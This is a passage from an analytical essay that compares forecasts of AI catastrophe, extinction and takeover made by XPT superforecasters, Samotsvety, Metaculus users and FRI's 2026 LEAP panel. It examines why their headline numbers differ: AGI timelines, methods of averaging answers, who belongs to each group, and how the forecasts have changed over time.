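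Good Judgment's 6% is also twice the XPT superforecasters' 3% for extinction alone. The two groups are different, but if we infer from these figures that half of existential catastrophes are extinctions, the table gives an odds ratio of 7.6 for 2200. Two fairly independent methods therefore give a ratio between 7 and 10 once both sides assume AGI. The Samotsvety member who answered 4% hardly disagrees with either group.

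### When each group expected AGI

The groups' published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are hard to compare because they used several definitions, so it is unclear whether differences in those forecasts explain the rest of the gap.

| Forecasters | What counts as AGI | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Oct 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | – | 74.8% |
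| XPT AI experts (five people) | Same | Oct 2022 | 9% | 46% | – | 87% |
| XPT superforecasters, survey | Cheap AI can replace all human labour, or an equally deep transformation | Nov 2022 to Feb 2023 | – | – | 13% | – |
| XPT AI experts, survey | Same | Nov 2022 to Feb 2023 | – | – | 20% | – |
| Samotsvety | Nearly the same as in the survey | Sept 2022 | – | 32% by 2042 | – | 73% |
| Samotsvety | AI passes a demanding Turing test | Jan 2023 | 31% | 63% | – | 81% |

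In the last row's Turing test, judges try to distinguish the AI from a person in the top 5% of ability who can consult experts.

The groups hardly differ for 2100, with the superforecasters at 74.8% and Samotsvety at 73% the month before the tournament closed. For 2050, a straight line between Samotsvety's figures for 2042 and 2100 gives about 38%, so its odds were a little over twice the superforecasters'. By January 2023, Samotsvety's odds were 6.6 times the superforecasters', but by then it was using a different definition and ChatGPT had come out.

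The XPT question, however, was about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say, so a forecaster who expected him to be easily impressed could give a high probability without expecting AI to take over everyone's job. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 implies about 42% by 2070, but superforecasters in the survey gave AGI only a 13% chance by that year. Some of the difference may come from who answered, because about 30 superforecasters forecast Bostrom's opinion and 78 took the survey.

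Other answers suggest that views on AGI were not very settled. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by 2072), though only 26% had put its chance by 2070 at half or better. The superforecasters also gave TAI by 2070 a 3.8% chance, but gave the same event, worded as growth of more than 15% in some year, a 3% chance by 2100, even though that deadline was later.

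If the survey's 13% is the better guide to what superforecasters believed, their timelines were much longer than Samotsvety's, whose figures imply about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070. Even so, timelines cannot explain much of the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts. If the superforecasters had also given AGI by 2070 a 52% chance, but still put the risk at 1% given AGI by then and 0.11% otherwise, their forecast for extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to 0.57%. The odds ratio between Samotsvety's 25% and their forecast would fall from 148 to 58, which closes about a fifth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. If they were certain of AGI by 2070, their forecast would rise to 1% and the ratio would still be 33.

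The same exercise can also start with a worried forecaster. Lifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022) estimates the chance that AGI arrives in each of five periods, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if it does. The table's two right-hand columns replace his timing with the superforecasters' forecasts of Bostrom's opinion, with the probability spread evenly between the years they answered for, and count AGI after 2100 as harmless.

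| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Lifland's chance of arrival | Contribution | Superforecasters' chance of arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | – | – |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
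| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 74.8% | 35.8% |

With the superforecasters' timelines, Lifland's risk estimate would fall from about 50% to about 36%. This drop supports his statement that timelines matter a fair bit but not overwhelmingly. Timelines would matter more to someone who thought an extra thirty years of safety research would nearly solve the problem, but Lifland evidently did not think so.

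The Metaculus forecasts also give reason to doubt that timelines are the main cause of the differences in catastrophe forecasts. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus's median date was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. The XPT superforecasters' median was 2060 for an "advanced AI" of intermediate difficulty, a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. Metaculus users therefore expected such systems decades sooner, yet the Metaculus Prediction for AI catastrophe in June 2022, 3.06%, was only slightly higher than the superforecasters' 2.13%. Different people answered the timeline and catastrophe questions, but forecasters could clearly expect AGI early without putting the probability of catastrophe anywhere near 25%.

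### How powerful AI will become

Peter McCluskey's account of the tournament is mostly about how powerful AI will become, which is a separate matter from when AGI will arrive. *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, quotes him as guessing that "something like half" of the disagreement about whether AI would have a big impact came from differing views of how powerful it would be this century. People sometimes take this as a claim about extinction forecasts, but the dispute over AI's impact is broader and might lead to many different risk estimates.

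McCluskey describes superforecasters who saw recent progress as the latest round of hype in a field that had overpromised for 75 years, always predicting human-level AI in about thirty years. They recalled that earlier technologies such as the internet had added less to GDP growth than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey thought the pattern had reversed and that by 2022 people were underrating AI, but he could not find a way to show it. His main success was with a participant who believed that nobody understood how an AI could grasp causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey wanted a measure of how much of human thinking the most general AI could replace. His impression was that the share had grown from under 1% to about 10%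 in a decade, but he had no solid evidence for either number.

FRI's tournament report, however, attributes little of the superforecasters' doubt to an expected "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls. It notes that superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. McCluskey replies that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean, since one person may see a system tuned for narrow tasks where another sees the first signs of general intelligence. That seems right, so similar benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of similar expectations about AI overall.

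The survey allows a rough test of McCluskey's guess, at least for extinction. If disagreement about AI's power explained half of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, the gap should shrink by about half when both groups assume powerful AI. The odds ratio between their forecasts of extinction by 2100 falls from 9.1 to 6.3 when both assume AGI, which closes 16% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. It falls to 3.1 when they assume TAI, which closes 49% of the gap, very close to McCluskey's guess.

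The match with McCluskey's guess is probably a coincidence. The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6% given AGI but only 3% given TAI, even though they thought TAI was less likely than AGI. At most 23 of them answered.

The superforecasters' growth forecasts suggest that they expected AGI to have fairly modest economic effects. In the tournament they gave a 2.75% chance that world GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2100. They gave AGI a 74.8% chance, which implies that no such year occurs in at least 96% of the futures in which Bostrom affirms AGI. Samotsvety gave TAI by 2100 an 81% chance, barring an earlier catastrophe. Its members may have had a looser definition of TAI than 15% growth, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 81% and about 3%.

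Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when FRI's survey had them assume that kind of explosive growth by 2070, which weakens what otherwise looks like good support for McCluskey. They still gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, the same as when they assumed AGI. Either they did not think explosive growth made AI much more dangerous, or they did not fully imagine a world they considered so unlikely.

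They may also have pictured AI that matches people without far surpassing them. The XPT had no question about superintelligence, but Alexander guesses that its forecasters would have split about 80–20 in favour of AGI by 2100 and about 50–50 on whether superintelligence would follow. He thinks this could explain why they gave AI catastrophe a lower probability than Metaculus did, even if they were no more optimistic about alignment. His guesses imply a 40% chance of superintelligence. If superintelligence causes all the risk, their 2.13% for catastrophe becomes 5.3% given superintelligence, close to the 6% he quotes from Metaculus in summer 2022. As he says, this does not explain their low figure for extinction, which would still be only about 1% given superintelligence.

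It also doesn't reconcile the superforecasters with Samotsvety. Suppose that only superintelligence is dangerous, and that the superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at 38% if it arrived. Their 3% forecast for extinction by 2200 would then imply only about an 8% chance that superintelligence follows AGI, even over 130 years. Some of them may have believed this, but it is far below Alexander's 50%.

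The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 project both strongly expected powerful AI, which is further evidence that the dispute is not about whether it is coming. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. McCluskey's concern fits the first of these, and the other three would divide people even if they agreed about the technology.

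### Catastrophes before advanced AI

Samotsvety's 25% is itself conditional, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", which makes it slightly higher than an unconditional forecast would be. As in the break-even test, even applying the superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe from any cause would lower the 25% only to about 23%. The odds ratio between Samotsvety's forecast and the superforecasters' 0.38% would then fall from 87 to 77.

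Samotsvety's own forecasts suggest a discount of about the same size. Its 81% forecast for TAI by 2100 assumes no earlier catastrophe, while its 73% forecast for AGI does not. If TAI and AGI meant the same thing, the ratio of the two probabilities would imply about a 10% chance that something else stops AI first.

Even correcting for the Metaculus community's 35% forecast of a catastrophe this century would only reduce the 25% to about 16%, for an odds ratio of 51. That correction is too large, because users attributed about a quarter of those catastrophes to AI, some of the others would come after APS-AI exists, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might only delay AI research.

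### Metaculus's questions about life after AGI

The Metaculus forecasts compared with the XPT's so far made no assumption about AGI. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question that assumes AGI has arrived. In October 2025, its community prediction was 2%, from 142 forecasters. The XPT superforecasters gave 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, given AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's odds of existential catastrophe are 30 times the Metaculus odds of extinction.

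The five-year limit probably lowers the answer, since an AI that took control in its third year might not kill everyone by its fifth. The size of this effect depends on how quickly extinction would follow. On a related question, 71 Metaculus users forecast when the last person would die, assuming an AI catastrophe drives humanity extinct before 2300. Their median was 2046, with a range from 2033 to 2086. People who expect AGI around 2030 and extinction in the 2040s would put much of the risk outside the five-year window.

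Metaculus can score this question only if people are still alive, in which case the answer is no. Users who care about points therefore have an incentive to enter the lowest probability the site allows, whatever they believe. The 2% may still reflect honest opinion, but this incentive makes it weak evidence that Metaculus users agree with the superforecasters about what AGI would do.

The other conditional question came from Lifland's thread, where a commenter announced in October 2022 that Metaculus had adopted it. The Metaculus version, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), divides the century into nearly the same periods as Lifland did. The outcome in the thread was an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the Metaculus title also refers to existential risk, so the question is most likely more comparable to Samotsvety's 38% than to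 a forecast of extinction.

The percentages displayed beside the periods are 50% for AGI before 2025, 50% for 2025 to 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. They appear under the heading "My Prediction", where a user's own entries go, and may be one person's forecast or just the starting positions of the sliders. That makes them unsuitable to quote as Metaculus's view. If they were the community's forecasts, they would place Metaculus near Samotsvety for early AGI and well below it for late AGI.

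## Averaging methods and the make-up of each group

Each headline number combines many people's forecasts, and the groups used different methods to combine them. FRI took a median, Lifland took a trimmed geometric mean of odds for Samotsvety, and Metaculus weights forecasts by recency or track record. The numbers also depend on who belongs to each group, and both FRI and Samotsvety have published separate results for some of their members.

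### Four averages of the same answers

The median is the middle answer once all of them are in order. The geometric mean of odds takes more work. For n forecasters with odds o₁ to oₙ:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

Suppose five people forecast 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%. Samotsvety's rule drops the lowest and highest forecasts, which leaves odds of 0.00301, 0.0101 and 0.0526. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.0117, which gives a pooled probability of 1.2%. Keeping all five forecasts raises the pooled probability to 1.7%. The arithmetic mean of the five probabilities is 11.3%.

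The odds ratio between 11.3% and 1% is 12.6, even though both averages come from the same five answers. The median and Samotsvety's rule give much closer results, with an odds ratio of 1.2. The table shows how each average shifts when one of the five people changes their answer.

| Change | Median | Geometric mean of odds, without the two extremes | Geometric mean of odds, all five | Arithmetic mean |
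|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 1% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.44% | 11.3% |
| 0.1% becomes zero | 1% | 1.2% | 0% | 11.3% |

The highest forecast contributes 10 of the arithmetic mean's 11.3 percentage points. The untrimmed geometric mean is sensitive to both very high and very low forecasts, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero.

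The best average depends on the purpose. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of responding to new evidence as the individual forecasts do. If all five people agree that a new discovery doubles the odds of disaster, their pooled odds double too. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 11.3% to 15.8%, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5. But someone who thinks that one of the five is right, and has no idea which, should believe the arithmetic mean. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention might reasonably take that view. The median's main attraction is that a few careless or eccentric answers barely move it, though a few well-informed ones barely move it either.

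To find a weighted median, Metaculus's software in effect sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds their weights until the sum passes half the total. If the people at 5% and 50% had updated recently and counted double, the total weight would be 7. The three lowest forecasts would add up to only 3, so the weighted median would be 5%, five times the ordinary median.

### One Metaculus question at 1% and 19%

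The early answers to lbiii's question about 5,000 survivors are a real example of this. Their mean is 19.1% and their median is 1%, an odds ratio of 23.

If everyone counted equally, the 44 forecasts added up to about 840 percentage points. The 22 forecasts in the lower half were at most 1% each, so they contributed at most 22 points, and the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. Eight people who were nearly certain of extinction and 36 people at 1% would produce almost the same median and mean as a group whose upper half was spread between 1% and 80%.

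Metaculus's median forecast is close to that of the superforecasters. Its mean forecast gives odds 62 times theirs and is close to Samotsvety's 25%, although Samotsvety's figure is for AI takeover.

### Would other averages close the gap?

The lowest forecast of takeover among Samotsvety's 11 members was 3%, so no method of averaging their answers could give a figure as low as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Even at 3%, the odds are 8 times the superforecasters' odds of extinction and 1.4 times their odds of catastrophe.

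Removing the highest and lowest forecasts changed Samotsvety's results only slightly. Recalculating from the published figures with the two removed forecasts (3% and 91.5%) included raises the geometric mean for takeover from 25% to about 27%, and for existential catastrophe given AGI from 38% to about 42%.

Samotsvety has not published its median, which could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 69%. A median of 3% would mean that six members gave 3% and the others gave close to 90%. That is hard to reconcile with Lifland's impression, from the group's earlier discussions, that almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, a deadline thirty years earlier. Even with a median of 5%, the odds ratio relative to the superforecasters' 0.38% would be about 14.

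Lifland's rule would put the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at zero, which is absurd. In the tournament's published data, six of them answered exactly zero, so dropping one answer at each end would leave five zeros and make the geometric mean zero. The six presumably meant that the risk was negligible, since nobody can be certain about 2100. But leaving out the zeros still doesn't support the idea that Samotsvety's rule produces higher numbers. Among all the superforecasters and experts who gave a non-zero answer, the median was 1.0% and the geometric mean of odds was about 0.4%, because very low forecasts pulled the geometric mean down further than high ones pulled it up. FRI's median therefore probably gave a higher estimate of the risk than Samotsvety's rule would have.

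Using arithmetic means would narrow the gap. For the same set of superforecasters and experts, the arithmetic mean was at most about 9%. Samotsvety's must be at least 29%, because its nine middle answers average at least 25% and the other two are 3% and 91.5%. The odds ratio between 29% and 9% is about 4. This comparison makes the groups look closer than they are, since the 9% leaves out forecasts of zero and includes the experts, whose forecasts were higher than the superforecasters'. Even so, much of the headline ratio of 87 depends on FRI's use of an average that gives the most worried superforecasters no more weight than anyone else. The difference between FRI's median and Samotsvety's trimmed geometric mean explains little or none of the gap.

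### How far the individual answers overlap

The superforecasters' non-zero forecasts of extinction range from about one in 100 billion to at least tens of percent. Samotsvety's forecasts of takeover, from 3% to 91.5%, fall largely within that range, and some superforecasters' forecasts also fall within Samotsvety's.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, while the lowest forecast of AI takeover at Samotsvety was 3%, which is eight times higher in odds. Some of that gap is due to the difference between the two outcomes.

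Across the whole tournament, including experts, the middle 90% of non-zero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of more than 600,000 in odds. That factor overstates how differently people would act, because someone at one in a million and someone at one in a billion would both ignore the risk. Still, the spread suggests that the 0.38% is more the midpoint of widely scattered answers than a shared view.

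The confidence intervals around the tournament's medians can give the opposite impression. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was struck by how narrow they were, since the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval for extinction from any cause was only twice the lower end. Another commenter explained that the interval is for the median forecast and does not measure the spread of forecasts around it. With 88 forecasters, a standard interval for the median covers roughly the answers ranked 35th to 54th. The 34 answers below that range and the 34 above it could be far more extreme without changing the interval.

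### Samotsvety's five outsiders

To reduce worries about in-group bias, Lifland calculated a separate result for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Their forecast was 14% for takeover by 2100, compared with 25% for the full group, and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, compared with 38%. If he dropped the highest and lowest answers here too, as his description of the method implies, each figure for the smaller group comes from three people.

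The five gave transformative AI by 2100 an 86% chance and AGI by 2100 a 77% chance, slightly above the full group's 81% and 73%. They gave AGI within 20 years a 26% chance, below the full group's 32%. Dividing 14% by 86% suggests a risk of about 16% once transformative AI exists, roughly half the full group's 31%, calculated the same way. So the members with a background in effective altruism mainly differed from the others in how dangerous they thought the technology would be.

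This may be a fair reason to lower the 25%. Six of Samotsvety's 11 members had been highly engaged in effective altruism, whereas about 9% of the tournament's superforecasters and 42% of its experts had ever attended an effective altruism meetup, a much lower bar. But the other five members' views are not independent, because several of them became more involved in the movement after joining Samotsvety and most of the group had worked through Carlsmith's report together. People may also join the movement because they have thought about AI and concluded that it is dangerous, in which case leaving them out removes information as well as bias. Lifland, whose own forecast for takeover was 35%, says he would give the most weight to individuals with great judgment who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, above any group average, including his own group's.

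### The tournament's best reciprocal scorers

FRI also looked separately at the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, but their forecasts were lower. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave extinction a 0.088% chance and catastrophe 1.82%. The drop was larger among AI experts. According to Hadshar, the five AI experts in the top fifth gave extinction 0.24%, lower than superforecasters as a whole, while all 29 AI experts gave it 3%. For catastrophe, the five gave 3%, compared with 12% for all 29.

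The table shows the odds ratio between Samotsvety's forecasts of takeover and the superforecasters' forecasts, depending on whom one includes.

| Samotsvety's members | Extinction, all 88 superforecasters (0.38%) | Extinction, top 16 (0.088%) | Catastrophe, all 88 (2.13%) | Catastrophe, top 16 (1.82%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 (25%) | 87 | 378 | 15 | 18 |
| The five outsiders (14%) | 43 | 185 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

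A writer can report a ratio for extinction anywhere from 43 to 378, for the same question and year, by changing which forecasters are included. Choosing a subgroup doesn't make the questions match, because the five outsiders were still forecasting takeover and the 16 top scorers were still forecasting deaths. It changes only whose opinions the ratio represents. Using a subgroup therefore has to be justified by showing that its members know better than the full group.

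FRI considers it plausible that the top scorers under reciprocal scoring are also right about distant events, but the method is too new for anyone to have established this. There is also some reason to doubt how it selects people, because Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. A participant who put extinction at 20% and assumed that other participants were nearly as worried would have scored badly for misjudging them, even if 20% was a sensible number.

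The scoring formula may be another reason. If FRI scored predictions by their squared distance from the true median in percentage points, as in the basic version of the method, guesses that were too low received only a small penalty. Someone who predicted that the superforecasters' median would be zero missed it by 0.38 points, while someone who predicted 3% missed it by 2.62 points and received a penalty almost 50 times as large. Such a score can screen out people who guess high, but it barely separates a guess of 0.01% from one of 0.38%.

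Participants with better scores gave lower risks from every source, not only AI, and people who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and pathogens. The subgroups may therefore differ partly in how inclined their members are to expect disasters in general. One commenter under FRI's announcement suspected that personality played a large role, particularly among the experts, half of whom dropped out. If so, the experts who stayed would be unusually open to strange ideas. This is still a guess, though FRI could test it with a personality questionnaire.

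### Complaints about effort and recruitment

In public comments after the results came out, some participants questioned whether the tournament's superforecasters deserved the label. One wrote that they were not a superforecaster, but that the organisers had apparently counted them as one. Only about a third of that person's group joined the discussion, and one member maintained that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A second participant saw answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability of an event by 2030 than by 2050, and a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. A third had seen similar answers and concluded that the selection of superforecasters had not been very strict.

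If the complaints are accurate, they weaken the argument that the 0.38% deserves special trust because of who produced it. But they are anecdotes from a handful of people, each of whom saw mainly their own team. The participant who complained about senseless answers did not know whether FRI had filtered them out, and had put extinction from AI at 22%, so was hardly neutral about colleagues who put it near zero. Other participants remember the tournament differently. One thought the best discussions came in the later stages, after some of the critics had stopped taking part. Another, commenting under FRI's announcement, reported spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and found other people's notes hard to read because they seemed hastily written. A participant on the opposite side from the AI-worried critics complained too, and thought that most of the people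 worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

Forecasters who put in little effort would not necessarily have given low numbers. The tournament's background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, and a forecaster in a hurry could have copied that figure. A biology expert admitted to doing something similar on the AI questions, going along with everyone else's predictions for lack of anything to add.

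The median also limits the effect of careless low forecasts. Removing some of them moves the median up by only half as many places, so discarding all six zeros would move it three places. The change in the percentage is less certain, because the answers near the middle were not close together. The absence of about ten people from FRI's later survey lowered the median from 0.38% to 0.225%. A few dozen bad answers at the low end could therefore have noticeably lowered the published figure. However, the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters from the tournament, barely changed their forecasts after spending eight more weeks on AI risk, although FRI had picked them partly for their good rationales.

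## Changes in the forecasts since 2022

XPT participants submitted their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Metaculus forecasters in 2025 had seen three more years of AI progress. If their estimate is higher than the XPT superforecasters', the two groups may disagree, or the Metaculus forecasters may just have had more information, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. The date of a forecast can make a large difference. For example, the Metaculus Prediction for AI catastrophe doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, although the questions stayed the same.

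Samotsvety published its survey in September 2022, while the tournament was still running, so Samotsvety's forecasters and the tournament's superforecasters had seen nearly the same evidence about AI. The difference in timing explains almost none of the gap between Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Samotsvety does not seem to have published a newer takeover forecast. Its October 2024 post on the risk of various disasters over the next ten years still referred readers to the 2022 survey for AI risk and to the January 2023 update for AGI timelines. That update put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 81%, up from 73%, though it used a different definition of AGI. If the members' estimate of the chance of takeover given AGI had stayed the same, this increase would have raised their overall takeover forecast only from 25% to about 28%.

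A forecast can change without any news. One of the Samotsvety members who estimated the chance of AI killing a million people in a year said their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested polling themselves repeatedly and averaging the answers. The odds ratio between those two estimates is 125, larger than the headline gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. Averaging over many people smooths out such swings, but Samotsvety had only six answers to average.

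Journalists still quote the 2022 figures as though they were current. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) lists the tournament's 2.1% and 0.38% beside a 30.5% forecast that nine unnamed "expert forecasters" made in 2023. The 30.5% is for an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, so it differs from the tournament's figures in outcome and deadline as well as in when it was made.

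### The 2026 survey

In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most of their early forecasts, the experts expected far less progress than the heads of AI companies, who were describing superintelligence as imminent.

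The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the survey used the same death toll and five-year window as the XPT, so it is a much better guide to what has changed since 2022 than any Metaculus figure. Its wording about causes may be slightly narrower, because FRI's post refers at one point to catastrophes "directly caused by AI". That might exclude a nuclear war that AI only made more likely, which XPT participants counted.

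FRI's post gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters' figures, and the forecasts that apparently assume no particular speed, come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek news site's version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article. These figures are secondhand but consistent with FRI's own. The article says both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, and the experts' 5% for 2100 is half the 10% FRI reports under that assumption.

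| AI catastrophe, median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, XPT, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, LEAP, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, LEAP, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, LEAP, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

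The superforecasters' forecast for 2100 has hardly changed since 2022, rising from 2.13% to 2.4%, and the difference is small enough to be due to who was on each panel. But their forecast for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the period it covers is now about half as long. The annual risk it implies for the rest of this decade is therefore nearly twenty times higher than in 2022.

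FRI's highlights from the survey include no forecast of extinction, so nothing there updates the 0.38%.

FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Panelists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

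Any catastrophe on the XPT's scale would also count as one of these smaller events. Dividing the forecasts for 2050 suggests that, if AI did this much harm by then, superforecasters would see about a 1 in 80 chance of it also killing a tenth of humanity by then, and experts about 1 in 31. The two groups differ about whether harm will grow into catastrophe, much as the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him mainly about what would follow a trillion dollars of damage. Some LEAP panelists wrote that they expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before the death toll reached 10% of humanity.

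### Slow and rapid progress

The 10% is the most alarming figure in the survey and the easiest to misuse. It isn't directly comparable with the XPT's 2.13% because it comes from experts rather than superforecasters and is conditional on AI advancing rapidly by 2030. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that forecasters are five times as worried as in 2022.

Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The panel's 2025 survey also described a moderate scenario, between the other two. An overall forecast is an average over the scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is:

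P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%

Here m is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress. The 10% would be the experts' overall forecast only if they were certain of rapid progress.

FRI's highlights include neither m nor the scenarios' probabilities. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* reported a 28% chance of slow progress from the 2025 survey. If the experts still believed that in 2026, their overall 5% would imply an average risk of about 6.2% across the moderate and rapid scenarios, which is plausible. Doubling the superforecasters' 2.4% gives a risk of nearly 5% under rapid progress, still well below Samotsvety's 25%.

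The 28% is the probability that the rapid description of the end of 2030 would match reality better than the other two, so it could include outcomes in which AI cannot do everything described. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* objects that respondents had to choose among the three descriptions and could not answer "none of these". A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers were probabilities that a scenario would be the best match, and FRI agreed to correct its wording. A person who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in a world with superhuman robots might give less in a world that is only closer to that description than to the others.

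Experts gave catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, but this doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts: forecasting the economy if one party wins an election doesn't show what effect the victory itself would have. A world with rapid progress by 2030 probably also has fierce competition between AI companies and little regulation, and both could make AI more dangerous at any speed. FRI says only that the scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

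The scenarios also change the share of this century's catastrophe risk that experts attribute to AI, from a median of about 30% under slow progress to 67% under rapid progress. FRI calculated these medians from each respondent's own ratio of AI risk to total risk, which avoids dividing one group median by another. In 2022 the superforecasters' medians implied a share of 24%.

### How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

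By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute counts them, had known answers. The total usually quoted is 59, and the institute's count is probably higher because many questions had several deadlines. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

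Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
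| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By a rough calculation using Bayes' rule, the four results should probably raise the odds of the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor nearer 2.5 than 65. The higher figure comes from multiplying each group's four probabilities, which gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. This treats the results as independent, but a general improvement in language models would have raised all four together. The lower figure is the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities, and it counts the results as a single piece of evidence.

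Superforecasters caught up with the experts on other subjects, including climate technology, where the main error was to expect too much progress. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts forecast $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting less change than the experts made superforecasters more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

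Overall parity is therefore weak support for the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects things to go on as before will score well on such questions but would not predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

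The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but this does not show that their catastrophe forecasts were wrong. Catastrophe risk also depends on how AI systems will behave and how governments will respond, and the superforecasters could still be right about those.

### Faster progress and the danger from AGI

Faster progress affects a risk forecast most directly by making AGI likelier or bringing it forward. For 2100, though, the superforecasters' 2022 numbers left little room for this. They already gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by then. If all of their 2.13% for catastrophe came from futures with AGI, and they became certain of AGI without changing their minds about its dangers, the forecast would rise only to about 2.8%. (Their later survey answers, with just 13% for a more demanding kind of AGI by 2070, would leave more room.)

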